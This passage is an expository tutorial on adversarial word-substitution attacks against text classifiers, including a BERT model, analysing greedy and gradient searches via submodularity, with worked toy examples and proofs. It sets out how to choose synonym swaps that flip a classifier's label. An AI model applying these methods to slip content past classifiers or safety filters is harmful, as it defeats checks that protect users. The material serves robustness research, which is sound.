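# Submodular optimisation and greedy search for adversarial changes to text

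## Flipping a text classifier's label by changing a few words

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing one label from a fixed list, such as spam or not spam. An adversarial example is a text altered so that the classifier gets the label wrong, though a person reading it would still get it right. Replacing a few words with synonyms is often enough. Finding the right replacements is hard because the number of possible rewritings grows exponentially with the length of the text, so nobody can try them all. Many attacks therefore use greedy search, which repeatedly makes whichever single change helps most until the label flips or the allowed changes run out. Greedy search can do very badly in general, but on functions with diminishing returns, called submodular functions, there is a proven limit on how far it can fall short of the best solution. It therefore matters whether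 a classifier's score behaves like a submodular function.

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, attacked an LSTM (a neural network that processes a text word by word) that labelled film reviews as positive or negative. In one review, the writer called the acting, the plot and the choice of actors terrible, and the LSTM labelled it negative with 78.0% confidence. They changed "terrible" to "horrific" twice and to "horrifying" once, "considered" to "regarded" and "kids" to "youngsters". The label became positive, with 59.8% confidence, although a reader would still see the review as negative.

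### One short review

Suppose a sentiment classifier correctly labels the review "A dull film with a terrible plot" as negative, and an attacker wants it to output "positive". This classifier is the target classifier. The attacker may change four of the seven words, and their places in the text are called positions. (A position can also be a whole sentence, if the attacker paraphrases sentences.) Each position has a short list of permitted replacements, called its candidates: "dull" may become "slow", "flat" or "tedious"; "film" may become "picture", "movie" or "feature"; "terrible" may become "horrific", "dreadful" or "awful"; and "plot" may become "storyline", "story" or "narrative". The attacker doesn't change "a" or "with"; Alzantot and colleagues also left common articles and prepositions unchanged.

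The classifier computes a probability for each label and outputs the label with the highest. With two labels, flipping the label to "positive" means raising its probability above 50%. Some attacks require a higher probability. In *Adversarial Examples for Natural Language Classification Problems*, Kuleshov, Thakoor and colleagues (2018) ran their search until the wrong label reached a probability of 0.7, which excludes texts that barely flip. The target score is the number the search tries to raise. It may be the probability p of the wrong label, the logarithm of that probability, or the logit, which for two labels is ln(p/(1 − p)) and equals zero when p is 50%. If the review starts with a 12% chance of "positive", its logit is about −2.0, so the margin, the amount the score must rise before the label flips, is about 2.0.

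A flipped label reveals a weakness in the classifier only if the text keeps its meaning. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, point out that turning "good" into "bad" in "this was a good movie" changes the sentiment, so the classifier should change its label. Attackers therefore filter the candidate changes. Ebrahimi and colleagues required a replacement to be the same part of speech and have a very similar word vector. Under those rules they could flip only 41 reviews, 2% of the correctly classified ones in their test set, with one or two changes. Kuleshov and colleagues (2018) report flips for up to 90% of inputs, typically after replacing 10–30% of the words. The two figures don't measure the same weakness, because they come from different data and very different limits on what could be changed, but they show how much an attack's success depends on which changes the attacker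 counts as legitimate. The texts that remain after filtering make up the search space.

### What the attacker can see

A query is one run of the target classifier on one altered text. In a black-box attack, the attacker can learn about the classifier only through queries. In the usual setting, described by Alzantot and colleagues, the attacker doesn't know the architecture, parameters or training data, but can submit any text and get back the predicted label with its confidence. An outsider using a classifier over the internet is in roughly this position, provided that the service reveals its confidence scores. A white-box attacker can also see inside the network and compute gradients, the rates at which the target score would change if the numbers representing the input changed slightly.

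The budget, m, is the largest number of positions the attacker may change, and is separate from any limit on queries. For the seven-word review with m = 1, a black-box attacker needs twelve queries to try every one-word replacement (four positions, three candidates each), and can then submit a text with only one word changed. Authors tend to set the budget as a share of the text. Alzantot and colleagues allowed changes to 20% of a film review, and Kuleshov and colleagues (2018) allowed 50%.

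### Why image methods do not carry over

Research on adversarial examples first focused on images, where attacks rely mainly on gradients. A standard attack computes the gradient of the classifier's error with respect to every pixel, then shifts each pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error. Each shift is too small to notice, but thousands of them together can increase the error substantially.

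A text classifier typically represents each word as a vector of a few hundred numbers, called its embedding. An attacker can compute a gradient with respect to those numbers, but a small step from the vector for "dull" almost always lands on a point that isn't the vector of any word. In 2018, Gong and colleagues tried to solve this by moving to the nearest real word. *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021) criticises their method for treating every word as equally vulnerable and replacing them all, which produces nonsensical text. Readers can also see every changed word, so the attacker has to find a small combination of effective changes rather than a direction in which to move the vectors.

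Gradients can still help estimate the effect of a swap. HotFlip, Ebrahimi and colleagues' method, represents each symbol (a character in their main experiments, a word in a smaller one) by a vector with a 1 in that symbol's slot and 0 everywhere else. Swapping symbol a for symbol b moves the 1 from one slot to another, and the difference between the derivatives of the classifier's error at the two slots estimates how much that error would rise. One forward and one backward pass through the network give an estimate for every possible swap, whereas a black-box attacker would need a query for each. These estimates can be inaccurate because a derivative describes very small changes and a swap is a large one. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, note that the vectors of two synonyms may lie quite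 far apart, and such an estimate is least reliable over large distances.

### How many texts there are to try

If a text has W words and each has T candidate replacements, every word has T + 1 options, including staying unchanged. Excluding the original text, this gives (T + 1)^W − 1 altered texts, the count in Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), *Searching for a Search Method*. The short review has four open positions with three candidates each, so there are 4⁴ − 1 = 255 altered texts, and an attacker could try them all. For 20 words with 10 candidates each, there are 11²⁰ − 1, or about 6.7 × 10²⁰, and trying them all at a thousand queries a second would take about 21 billion years.

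Limiting the number of changed words to a budget m makes it feasible to check every possible text, but only when the original is short. With m = 3, the same 20 words allow 200 texts with one change, 19,000 with two and 1,140,000 with three. Checking all of these, about 1.16 million, takes a lot of computation but is possible. For a 100-word review and a budget of ten, there are about 1.7 × 10²³ texts with exactly ten changes. The film reviews that Alzantot and colleagues used averaged 229 words before the team cut them to 100.

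The difficulty of the search depends on how the changes interact, not on the number of combinations alone. If each change contributed a fixed amount regardless of the others, the attacker could measure each one separately and take the top m, without searching through the 10²⁰ combinations.

### Changes that overlap and changes that need each other

We can describe this with a set function, which assigns a number to every subset of a collection. Here the collection is the set of positions, and f(S) is the best target score the attacker can reach by changing only positions in S. The table gives invented values for the short review, with the logit of "positive" as the target score.

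| Positions open to change | Best replacements | f(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | −2.0 |
| film | picture | −1.2 |
| plot | storyline | −1.3 |
| dull | slow | −1.9 |
| terrible | horrific | −1.9 |
| film, terrible | picture, horrific | −1.1 |
| film, plot | picture, storyline | −1.0 |
| dull, terrible | slow, horrific | −0.4 |
| film, plot, dull | picture, storyline, slow | −0.9 |
| film, plot, terrible | picture, storyline, horrific | −0.9 |
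| film, dull, terrible | picture, slow, horrific | +0.4 |

The marginal gain of adding position v to a set S is the rise in f, f(S ∪ {v}) − f(S). Opening "plot" gains 0.7 when nothing else is open, but only 0.2 when "film" is already open.

A set function is monotone if it never falls when its set grows. This f is monotone because the attacker may change any word in the set but doesn't have to. Suppose every replacement for "plot" made the classifier rate the review lower. Then f({film, plot}) would equal f({film}), since the attacker would leave "plot" unchanged.

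The function f is modular if f(S) is a constant plus one fixed number for each position in S. In the table, "film" contributes 0.8 and "terrible" contributes 0.1, and together they contribute 0.9. *Advances in Set Function Learning* (2025) writes this condition as f(A) + f(B) = f(A ∪ B) + f(A ∩ B) for any two sets A and B.

Replacing "film" with "picture" and "plot" with "storyline" can have overlapping effects. Suppose "picture" and "storyline" both appear mostly in admiring reviews, and the network has a single internal feature for that style of writing. Once "picture" has switched the feature on, adding "storyline" has little further effect. According to *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues, 2021), such accidental associations are common because, with a large vocabulary and a finite set of training texts, many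 words will correlate with one label by chance.

A submodular function is one where interactions only ever go this way. Formally, whenever S lies inside T and v is outside T,

f(S ∪ {v}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {v}) − f(T).

With S empty, T = {film} and v = plot, this inequality becomes 0.7 ≥ 0.2. *Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Bilmes, 2022) gives a second definition, f(A) + f(B) ≥ f(A ∪ B) + f(A ∩ B) for all A and B, and proves that it is equivalent to the first. Substituting A = S ∪ {v} and B = T into the second definition and rearranging gives the first. To prove the converse, we add the elements of A that are not in B one at a time, once starting from A ∩ B and once starting from B. By the first definition, each element adds at least as much to the smaller set as to the larger one. Summing these gains gives f(A) − f(A ∩ B) ≥ f(A ∪ B) − f(B), which rearranges to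 the second definition.

"Dull" and "terrible" break the rule. Suppose part of the network responds only to the harshest word present. Softening one of the two words leaves the other to trigger it. Either change alone gains 0.1, but both together gain 1.6, so softening "terrible" gains 1.5 once "dull" has been softened. A function is supermodular if its marginal gains never shrink as items are added. Bilmes illustrates the difference with what people would pay for drinks. Coffee and tea are worth less together than separately, since either will wake you up, while coffee and milk are worth more together. A price list containing both kinds of pair is neither submodular nor supermodular. The definition of submodularity must hold for every pair of sets, so a single pair of words like "dull" and "terrible" is enough to violate it.

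Greedy search can also miss a flip that is possible within the budget. With a budget of three, greedy search on this table chooses "film" first (a gain of 0.8), then "plot" (0.2), then either of the remaining words (0.1), and finishes at −0.9 with the label still negative. Choosing "film", "dull" and "terrible" would have reached +0.4 and flipped the label. Greedy search misses that set because changing either "dull" or "terrible" adds little until the other has changed.

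### The first attacks, and a condition for greedy search

Several attacks published in 2017 and 2018 used greedy or gradient search without explaining when it should work. Alzantot and colleagues instead used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered texts and recombines the more successful ones. The 2018 paper by Kuleshov and colleagues tried every permitted one-word change, kept the best and repeated. HotFlip ranked changes by gradient and used beam search, which keeps several of the best partial solutions at each step instead of one. Plain greedy search did worse in its character-level experiments, especially when the attacker required a confident wrong label, suggesting that the best individual changes were not always the best in combination. Gong and colleagues relied even more on the gradient. Lei and colleagues, whose paper first appeared as a preprint in 2018, showed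 that replacing the classifier with its linear approximation around the original text, as this method does, makes f modular, as if no two changes interacted. In their own comparison, on Yelp reviews with up to 20% of the words open to change, the gradient method flipped 9.1% of a convolutional network's labels and the one-word-at-a-time greedy method flipped 45.0%, though the gradient method was about seven times faster. They also showed that if f is both monotone and submodular, greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the best value that any set of m positions could achieve, and they proved submodularity for simplified versions of two kinds of network then commonly used to classify text.

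## Writing the attack as a function of the set of changed positions

Lei and colleagues introduced the set function f to state the attack exactly, so that they could ask how well greedy search solves it. A text x has n parts, which are usually words but can also be sentences or, for a malware detector, pieces of code. Each part has up to k − 1 candidate replacements, numbered from 1, and 0 leaves the part unchanged. The index vector l describes a complete attack by listing n of these numbers, with the i-th giving the choice for position i. The altered text is T_l(x).

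For "A dull film with a terrible plot", n is 7 and k is 4. If the candidates keep the order in which they first appeared, "slow" is candidate 1 for "dull", "flat" is 2 and "tedious" is 3. The vector l = [0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0] produces "A slow picture with a horrific plot", which has a target score of +0.4. Changing the second entry to 3 produces "A tedious picture with a horrific plot". The entries for "A", "with" and "a" are always 0 because those words have no candidates.

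The number of non-zero entries in l, written ‖l‖₀, is the number of changed positions, so the budget becomes the condition ‖l‖₀ ≤ m. The embedding V turns the altered text into numbers, and C_y turns those numbers into the target score for the wrong label y. The attacker's problem is to

maximise C_y(V(T_l(x))) over all l with ‖l‖₀ ≤ m.

Lei and colleagues then separate the choice of positions from the choice of replacements. The support of l, supp(l), is the set of positions where l is not zero. For a set of positions S, they define

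f(S) = the maximum of C_y(V(T_l(x))) over all l with supp(l) ⊆ S,

and the attacker looks for the set of at most m positions with the highest f(S). This gives the same answer as the first version. Any l with at most m non-zero entries is available when S is its own support, and no set of m positions allows an l with more than m. For S = {dull, terrible}, for example, f compares 16 texts, since each word has four options, and returns −0.4, the score with "slow" and "horrific".

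### Monotone by construction, but costly to compute

The attacker can always leave an extra position unchanged, so f is monotone for every classifier. Monotonicity is one of the two conditions for the greedy bound. The other, submodularity, depends on the classifier.

The maximum in f makes it slow to compute. A set S allows k^|S| texts, and for an arbitrary classifier any of them could have the highest score, so a black-box attacker has to query them all. With three candidates plus the original word at each position, three positions need 4³ = 64 queries, and ten need 4¹⁰, or about a million. Lei and colleagues state that greedy search takes time polynomial in n when f is submodular. That is true if the attacker can obtain each value of f quickly, or if m stays fixed as texts get longer. If the budget is 20% of the words, the exponent grows with the length of the text.

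Practical greedy search needs far fewer queries because it keeps earlier replacements fixed. With 20 positions, 10 candidates each and a limit of five changes, it makes 200 queries to choose the first change, 190 to choose the second, and 900 in total. Greedy search on the exact f would need about 2.4 million, even if the attacker stored and reused every earlier answer.

The faster search can miss texts that f covers. Suppose "slow" were the best replacement for "dull" on its own, but "flat" worked better once "horrific" had replaced "terrible". The exact f({dull, terrible}) would use "flat", but a search that had already chosen "slow" couldn't change it.

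### Sets of positions and sets of pairs

A search that fixes its replacements chooses pairs, each made of a position and a candidate word to put there. *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses these pairs as the ground set, the collection whose subsets the function scores. The short review has 12 pairs. Since a position can hold only one word, a set may include at most one pair from each position, a kind of constraint called a partition matroid. Each permitted set describes exactly one text, so the attacker can find the set's value with one query.

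A function defined this way need not be monotone. Adding the pair (plot, narrative) may lower the score, and the attacker can't ignore a pair once it is in the set. The constraint is also more complicated than a limit on size, so the 1 − 1/e bound doesn't automatically apply. So a proof that f is submodular over positions doesn't by itself cover the search attackers usually run. But the two searches make the same choices if the best option for each position never depends on the other changes, as in the invented scores for the short review.

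*Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack on Discrete Data* takes an intermediate approach. It also uses pairs, but scores a set by the best text that any subset of its pairs can produce. The function is monotone because the attacker can again ignore unhelpful pairs, but a set can now produce up to 2^|S| texts, and each greedy step has to combine every new pair with the subsets of the earlier ones. Bao, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-dimensional Categorical Inputs*, criticise greedy attacks for this reason, saying that the computation grows geometrically with the number of changes. This criticism applies to searches that reconsider earlier changes, whereas a search that keeps them fixed needs slightly fewer queries at each step, as in the example with 900.

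| Ground set | Texts behind one value | Always monotone? | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions, best replacements chosen inside f | up to k^\|S\| | yes | Lei and colleagues |
| Pairs, best subset chosen inside f | up to 2^\|S\| | yes | *Attackability Characterization* |
| Pairs, all of them applied | 1 | no | Liu and colleagues |

### Why no fast exact method is likely

Lei and colleagues prove that finding the best attack is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time method that worked for every classifier would also solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists. The proof starts from subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a given list add up to exactly a target W, which is already known to be NP-hard.

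Suppose the numbers are 4, 7, 9 and 15, and the target sum W is 20. In a four-word text, each word's vector has one of these numbers as its first coordinate and zeros elsewhere. Each word has one candidate replacement, whose vector is all zeros, and the budget is four. Replacing a word removes its number from the sum of the first coordinates. The target score is −(sum − 20)², so the original text, with a sum of 35, scores −225. Replacing the fourth word leaves 4 + 7 + 9 = 20 and raises the score to 0, the highest possible value. In general, the attacker can reach 0 exactly when some subset of the numbers adds up to W, so anyone who could always find the best attack quickly could also solve subset sum quickly.

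The paper's appendix mistakenly maximises the squared distance to the target, when it should minimise it (or, as above, maximise the negative squared distance). Under the printed version, the attacker would want the sum furthest from 20. For positive numbers, that always means replacing every word or none, which is easy to check. The surrounding text refers to the best approximation of the target, so the intended meaning is clear. However, the corrected score is concave in the word vectors, whereas the proposition is that the problem is hard even for some convex classifiers.

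The claim about convex classifiers is still true, but it needs a different construction. One can be based on max-cut, the NP-hard problem of dividing the nodes of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. Each word stands for a node and each coordinate of the word vectors for a link. In each coordinate, the word at one end of the link has +1, the word at the other end has −1, and all other words have 0. Each word's only candidate replacement has the same vector with the signs reversed. If the words at both ends of a link are replaced or both are left alone, their entries cancel; otherwise they add up to 2 or −2. The squared length of the summed vectors is therefore four times the number of links between replaced and unreplaced words. Squared length is convex, so maximising a convex score can be as hard as max-cut.

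The max-cut construction also shows that the problem is hard even with small numbers, since its vectors contain only 1, 0 and −1. Subset sum is hard only when the numbers have many digits, because a table of reachable sums solves it quickly for small whole numbers. Neither construction looks much like a trained text classifier, though, so the classifiers people actually use may be easier to attack.

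### The linear approximation

One way around the hardness is to replace the classifier with something simpler. If v = V(x) is the embedding of the original text, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

C_y(V(T_l(x))) ≈ C_y(v) + ∇C_y(v) · (V(T_l(x)) − v).

The embedding consists of the word vectors laid end to end, so the dot product splits into one term for each word. The term for position i is the gradient with respect to that word's vector, multiplied by the difference between the new vector and the old one. No term involves two positions. The attacker can therefore pick the best candidate for each position separately and call its predicted gain wᵢ, with wᵢ = 0 if every candidate would lower the score. The approximate objective is then

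f(S) ≈ f(∅) + the sum of wᵢ over all i in S,

which is modular. The attacker sorts the wᵢ and changes the m positions with the largest values. Lei and colleagues show that the same thing happens when the embedding is a bag of words, a list of how often each word in the vocabulary occurs. There, the predicted gain from a swap is the gradient at the new word's slot minus the gradient at the old word's slot. For a logistic regression on word counts, whose logit is a weighted sum of the counts, the approximation is exact on the logit scale and sorting finds the best attack.

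For other classifiers, sorting can fail even if the approximation predicts the effect of each change on its own perfectly. In the short review, the single gains are 0.8 for "film", 0.7 for "plot" and 0.1 each for "dull" and "terrible". With a budget of three, sorting picks "film", "plot" and one of the other two. The predicted final score is −0.4, but the actual score is −0.9 because the gains from "film" and "plot" overlap. Sorting misses the set that flips the label, "film", "dull" and "terrible", because its predicted score is lower, at −1.0.

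The predictions for single changes are often wrong as well. For a smooth classifier, the error is at most proportional to the squared distance between the old and new embeddings, so a synonym twice as far away can produce four times the error.

Many networks aren't smooth because they use ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. If a unit's input is −0.5 for the original text, its output and gradient are both zero, so the approximation predicts that no replacement will affect the output. But a synonym that raises the input to 1.5 raises the output from 0 to 1.5. The approximation can also overestimate a change. If the input starts at 0.3 and a synonym lowers it by 2, the approximation predicts that the output will fall by 2, but it can fall by only 0.3. Lei and colleagues blame ReLU units and distant synonyms for the low success rate of attacks based purely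 on gradients.

### Logits, probabilities and log-probabilities

The definition of f does not specify the units of the target score. Lei and colleagues introduce C_y as a probability, but they prove submodularity for a convolutional network without its final softmax layer, which converts raw scores into probabilities. The difference matters because a function can be submodular when measured in one unit but not in another.

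Suppose a text starts with a logit of −4 and each of three changes adds exactly 2, whatever else the attacker changes. On the logit scale, f is modular. The other two scales give different results:

| Changes made | Logit | Probability | Gain in probability | Log-probability | Gain in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0.018 | – | −4.02 | – |
| 1 | −2 | 0.119 | 0.101 | −2.13 | 1.89 |
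| 2 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.381 | −0.69 | 1.43 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.881 | 0.381 | −0.13 | 0.57 |

The second change adds nearly four times as much probability as the first, so f is not submodular on the probability scale. In log-probability, each gain is smaller than the last. *Convex Analysis and Optimization with Submodular Functions* (2010) proves the general rule. If each item contributes a fixed non-negative amount and g is concave, then g applied to the total is submodular, because a concave function rises less from the same step when the starting total is larger. Conversely, if g gives a submodular function for every choice of non-negative amounts, g must be concave.

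Log-probability is concave in the logit everywhere, but probability is convex below a logit of 0 and concave above it. In a two-label attack, the wrong label's probability starts below 50%, and the attack can stop as soon as it passes 50%. Almost the whole search therefore happens where changes with additive effects on the logit produce growing gains in probability.

Taking logarithms doesn't always restore diminishing returns. Liu and colleagues used BERT, a neural network pretrained on large amounts of text, to classify film reviews, and tried to raise the probability of "negative" for one review, starting from about 0.0000243. Replacing one word with "get" raised it by 0.0000029, but after another word had become "cinema", the same replacement raised it by 0.0000048. The second gain is still larger in log-probability, at 0.165 compared with 0.113, and the logit gives practically the same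 figures at such small probabilities. This one example is enough to show that f isn't submodular for this classifier and text, but not how often such pairs occur.

Greedy search itself is unaffected by the choice among these three units. Each is an increasing function of the others, so the text with the highest probability also has the highest log-probability and the highest logit, and every greedy step is the same. (Raw scores before the softmax are different. With three or more labels, a change can raise the raw score for y while raising another label's score even more, so the probability of y falls.)

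The guarantee's meaning depends on the unit in which f is measured. Suppose a text starts at a logit of −4 and the best set of m changes would take it to 2. If f is monotone and submodular in a given unit, greedy search achieves at least 63% of the best possible rise in that unit. In probability, this would guarantee a final probability of at least 56%, enough to flip the label, but it would guarantee only 45% in logits and 21% in log-probability.

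If f strictly increases whenever the set of changed positions grows, an increasing change of scale can make it submodular. *Supermodularity is not Falsifiable* (Chambers and Echenique, 2006) proves the corresponding result for supermodular functions, which economists had long used to describe goods that are worth more together. Reversing the signs and the order gives the result for submodularity. One suitable scale is −e^(−λf), where λ is at least ln 2 divided by the smallest marginal gain of f.

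The resulting guarantee can be almost useless. The smallest gain listed for the short review is 0.1, so λ = 7 is large enough for the listed values. If r is the rise in the logit, the new scale is equivalent to 1 − e^(−7r), which runs from 0 towards 1. Softening "dull" alone now adds 0.503, and softening "terrible" afterwards adds 0.497, so even this pair has diminishing returns. But a guarantee of 63% of the best possible value on the new scale ensures a rise of only 0.14 in the logit, from −2.0 to −1.86, which is far less than the 0.8 that greedy search gains with its first change.

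No increasing rescaling can make f submodular if changing either of two words alone leaves the score exactly where it was but changing both raises it. On every scale, each single change has zero gain while the two together have a positive gain. *A Note on Ordinal Submodularity* (2026) lists conditions that depend only on how a function ranks sets, so an increasing rescaling does not affect whether f meets them. One of them is that if f(X) ≤ f(X ∩ Y), then f(X ∪ Y) ≤ f(Y). For a monotone f, this means that positions which add nothing to a set must also add nothing to any larger set. By the mirror image of Chambers and Echenique's main theorem, some increasing rescaling makes a monotone f submodular if and only if f meets this condition.

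## Greedy search and what it guarantees

Greedy search begins with the unaltered text, so its starting set, S₀, is empty. At each step it computes the marginal gain of every position outside the set and adds the position with the largest gain. It stops after m steps. With n open positions, it evaluates f n times in the first step, n − 1 times in the second, and at most nm times in total. Attacks usually stop sooner if they can. Lei and colleagues' sentence search stops when the target score reaches 0.7 or when it has rewritten a set share of the sentences.

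If f is monotone and submodular, greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest gain that any m positions could produce. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved this general result about set functions in *An analysis of approximations for maximizing submodular set functions—I* (1978). Lei and colleagues apply it directly to obtain their guarantee for text attacks.

### The proof

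Let O be a best set of m positions, and let Sᵢ be the greedy set after i steps. The proof shows that the next step closes at least 1/m of the gap between their values, f(O) − f(Sᵢ).

Start by adding all of O to the greedy set. Since f is monotone, the extra positions can't lower the score:

f(O) ≤ f(Sᵢ ∪ O).

Now add the members of O to Sᵢ one at a time. Each of them joins a set that contains Sᵢ, so by submodularity it adds no more than it would have added to Sᵢ alone. Therefore

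f(Sᵢ ∪ O) − f(Sᵢ) ≤ the sum of f(Sᵢ ∪ {v}) − f(Sᵢ) over all v in O.

Greedy search picks the position with the largest marginal gain, so no term in this sum can exceed f(Sᵢ₊₁) − f(Sᵢ), the gain of the step it actually takes. There are at most m terms. Putting the lines together,

f(O) − f(Sᵢ) ≤ m × (f(Sᵢ₊₁) − f(Sᵢ)).

Each step closes at least 1/m of the remaining gap, so after m steps the gap is at most (1 − 1/m)^m times its original size, f(O) − f(∅). This factor is at most 1/e because 1 − x ≤ e^(−x), which proves the bound. The proof uses submodularity only once, to compare the joint gain from O with the sum of its separate gains. If that comparison holds only approximately, a weaker bound still holds.

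For small budgets the exact factor is noticeably better than 63%:

| Budget m | Guaranteed share of the best gain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 75.0% |
| 3 | 70.4% |
| 5 | 67.2% |
| 10 | 65.1% |
| 20 | 64.2% |

### A share of the gain, not of the score

The theorem compares how much the greedy set and the best set, O, each raise f above its value for the unaltered text. Textbooks often state the guarantee as a share of the best value, f(O), because they assume that f is never negative. Buchbinder and Feldman (2017), in *Submodular Functions Maximization Problems*, keep the value for the unaltered text in their proof until the last line, where they use that assumption to drop it.

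When the objective is a probability, the guarantees on the gain and on the final value both hold, but the one on the gain is stronger. Suppose the wrong label starts at 30% and the best m changes would raise it to 60%. Greedy search is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the 30-point gain, which brings the probability to about 49%. A guarantee of 63% of the final value would ensure only 38%, which is 8 points above the start.

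When the score is a logit, greedy search may not reach 63% of the best value. If the score starts at −2 and the best set raises it to +0.5, the guaranteed rise is 63% of 2.5, or 1.58, which leaves the score at −0.42. Taking 63% of +0.5 would give +0.32, on the other side of the decision boundary. Lei and colleagues describe their result as an approximation of the optimal solution. That wording is correct for the probabilities they use to introduce the problem, but their proof for convolutional networks uses raw scores, which can be negative, so the guarantee there has to refer to the gain.

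### Why no fast method has a better guarantee

An attacker with more time could try every possible first position and run greedy search from each one. Nemhauser and Wolsey (1978), in *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function*, analyse a family of methods like this. The method enumerates all sets of q positions, completes each one greedily, and keeps the best result. For a fixed budget m, this takes on the order of n^(q+1) computations and guarantees a share of

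1 − ((m − q)/m) × ((m − q − 1)/(m − q))^(m − q).

With q = 0 this is the ordinary greedy bound. For a budget of three, q = 1 raises the guarantee from 70% to 83%, and q = 2 raises it to 100%, because the method then tries every set of three. The gain is much smaller for larger budgets: with a budget of ten, the guarantee rises from 65.1% to 68.8% for q = 1 and 72.5% for q = 2. Each increase of one in q multiplies the computation by roughly the number of positions.

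Nemhauser and Wolsey's main result is that no algorithm limited to the same order of computations can guarantee more. If q stays fixed while m grows, the formula falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, so a method that looks up only polynomially many values of f cannot guarantee a higher percentage for all monotone submodular functions and budgets.

This kind of limit applies to a black-box attacker, who can only query f for its values. *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* (Dutta, Gharesifard and Smith, 2026) contrasts this with having a compact description of the function, whose structure an algorithm can exploit. A white-box attacker has such a description in the network's weights. The limit of 1 − 1/e still holds in general. Bilmes cites a 1998 proof by Uriel Feige that no polynomial-time algorithm can do better unless P = NP.

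Both results concern the worst function in a large class, and a particular text may be much easier. The curvature c partly measures this by showing how much of its value a position can lose when every other position has already been changed. It equals 1 minus the smallest ratio, across all positions, of the marginal gain when a position is added last to its gain when added first. Dutta and colleagues give the resulting greedy guarantee as (1 − e^(−c))/c. If every position keeps at least half of its original gain, c is at most 0.5 and greedy search achieves at least 79% of the best gain. If c = 0, the function is modular and greedy search is optimal. More elaborate algorithms can reach 1 − c/e, about 82% at c = 0.5, and no polynomial-time method can improve on that in general.

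Curvature is hard to use in a text attack, though. Measuring the gain from adding a position last means comparing f for the whole text with f for all but that position. Each value is a maximum over exponentially many texts, and an attacker who could compute such maxima easily would have little need for a bound.

### Three words and five features

Greedy search can miss a flip even when f satisfies every condition of the theorem. Suppose a network has five internal features that favour the wrong label. Features a, b, c and d each add 1 to the target score when a replacement raises them, and e adds 0.1. Raising the same feature twice adds nothing more. The attacker can change three words, each with one candidate:

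| Words changed | Features raised | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b | 2.0 |
| 2 | c, d | 2.0 |
| 3 | a, c, e | 2.1 |
| 1 and 2 | a, b, c, d | 4.0 |
| 1 and 3 | a, b, c, e | 3.1 |
| 2 and 3 | a, c, d, e | 3.1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | a, b, c, d, e | 4.1 |

This function is submodular because a word's marginal gain is the total value of its features that no earlier change has raised, and making more changes first never adds to these features. Buchbinder and Feldman use coverage functions like this one to illustrate submodularity.

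With a budget of two, greedy search first takes word 3, which gains 2.1, while words 1 and 2 gain 2.0 each. Words 1 and 2 then gain only 1 each, because word 3 has already raised a and c. Adding either one brings the total to 3.1, while the best pair, words 1 and 2, gains 4.

These numbers are consistent with the theorem. The gap starts at 4, so the first step must close at least half of it, or 2, and it closes 2.1. The second step must close at least half of the remaining 1.9, or 0.95, and it closes 1. Greedy search ends with 77.5% of the best gain, slightly above the 75% guaranteed for a budget of two. If the value of e were close to zero, but still enough to make word 3 the first choice, the share would fall almost to 75%, so no higher guarantee is possible for this algorithm with two changes.

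Now suppose the margin is 3.5. Changing words 1 and 2 flips the label, but greedy search stops at a gain of 3.1 and reports a failure. A third change would have raised its gain to 4.1 and flipped the label.

Greedy search achieves a large share of the best possible gain here but still fails to flip the prediction. The theorem guarantees a flip within the budget only if the best possible gain exceeds the margin by enough to cover what greedy search might lose. For large budgets, that gain must be at least 1.58 times the margin (1/0.632 ≈ 1.58). For a budget of two, it must be at least 1.33 times the margin. In this example that is 4.67, which is more than changing all three words can produce.

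On a test set containing only texts like this one, greedy search with a budget of two would have an attack success rate of 0%, even though two changes to each text could flip every label. A guarantee of 63% of the gain therefore does not, on its own, ensure that greedy search will flip any particular share of labels.

### Letting greedy search make more changes

The proof doesn't require greedy search to stop after m steps. If it takes ℓ steps, the gap to the best set of m positions shrinks by the factor 1 − 1/m each time, so greedy search achieves at least

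1 − (1 − 1/m)^ℓ ≥ 1 − e^(−ℓ/m)

of the best m-step gain.

| Greedy steps | Guaranteed share of the best m-step gain |
|---|---|
| m | 63.2% |
| 2m | 86.5% |
| 3m | 95.0% |
| 5m | 99.3% |

In the three-word example, the theorem guarantees that three greedy steps achieve at least 1 − (1/2)³, or 87.5%, of the best two-step gain. That is a gain of at least 3.5, which equals the margin, so the theorem alone shows that a third change is enough.

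The guarantee doesn't account for whether readers will notice the extra changes. If readers notice something odd when more than ten words of a 100-word review are replaced, a guarantee that requires thirty replacements is of little use. The guarantee also compares greedy search with the best set of m positions, even though greedy search is changing 3m. It doesn't imply that greedy search gets 95% of what the best set of 3m positions could achieve.

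The bound also falls short when the best m changes only just flip the label. Greedy search is guaranteed to reach at least 95% of the margin after 3m steps and 99.3% after 5m, but the bound never reaches 100%. Finding how many steps guarantee a flip takes a slightly different argument.

### The smallest set that flips the label

An attacker may instead want to flip the label with as few changes as possible. This means finding the smallest set S for which f(S) − f(∅) is at least the margin. Bilmes calls this problem submodular set cover and describes it as a dual of the fixed-budget problem. Greedy search picks positions as before but continues until the label flips.

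Call the margin Δ and the size of the smallest flipping set m*. Before the flip, the shortfall is the part of the margin that greedy search has yet to cover. The smallest flipping set would cover all of it, so by the earlier proof, with m* in place of m, the next greedy step closes at least 1/m* of the shortfall. Suppose greedy search flips the label at step T, and let δ be the shortfall just before that step. Then δ is at most Δ × e^(−(T − 1)/m*), and rearranging gives

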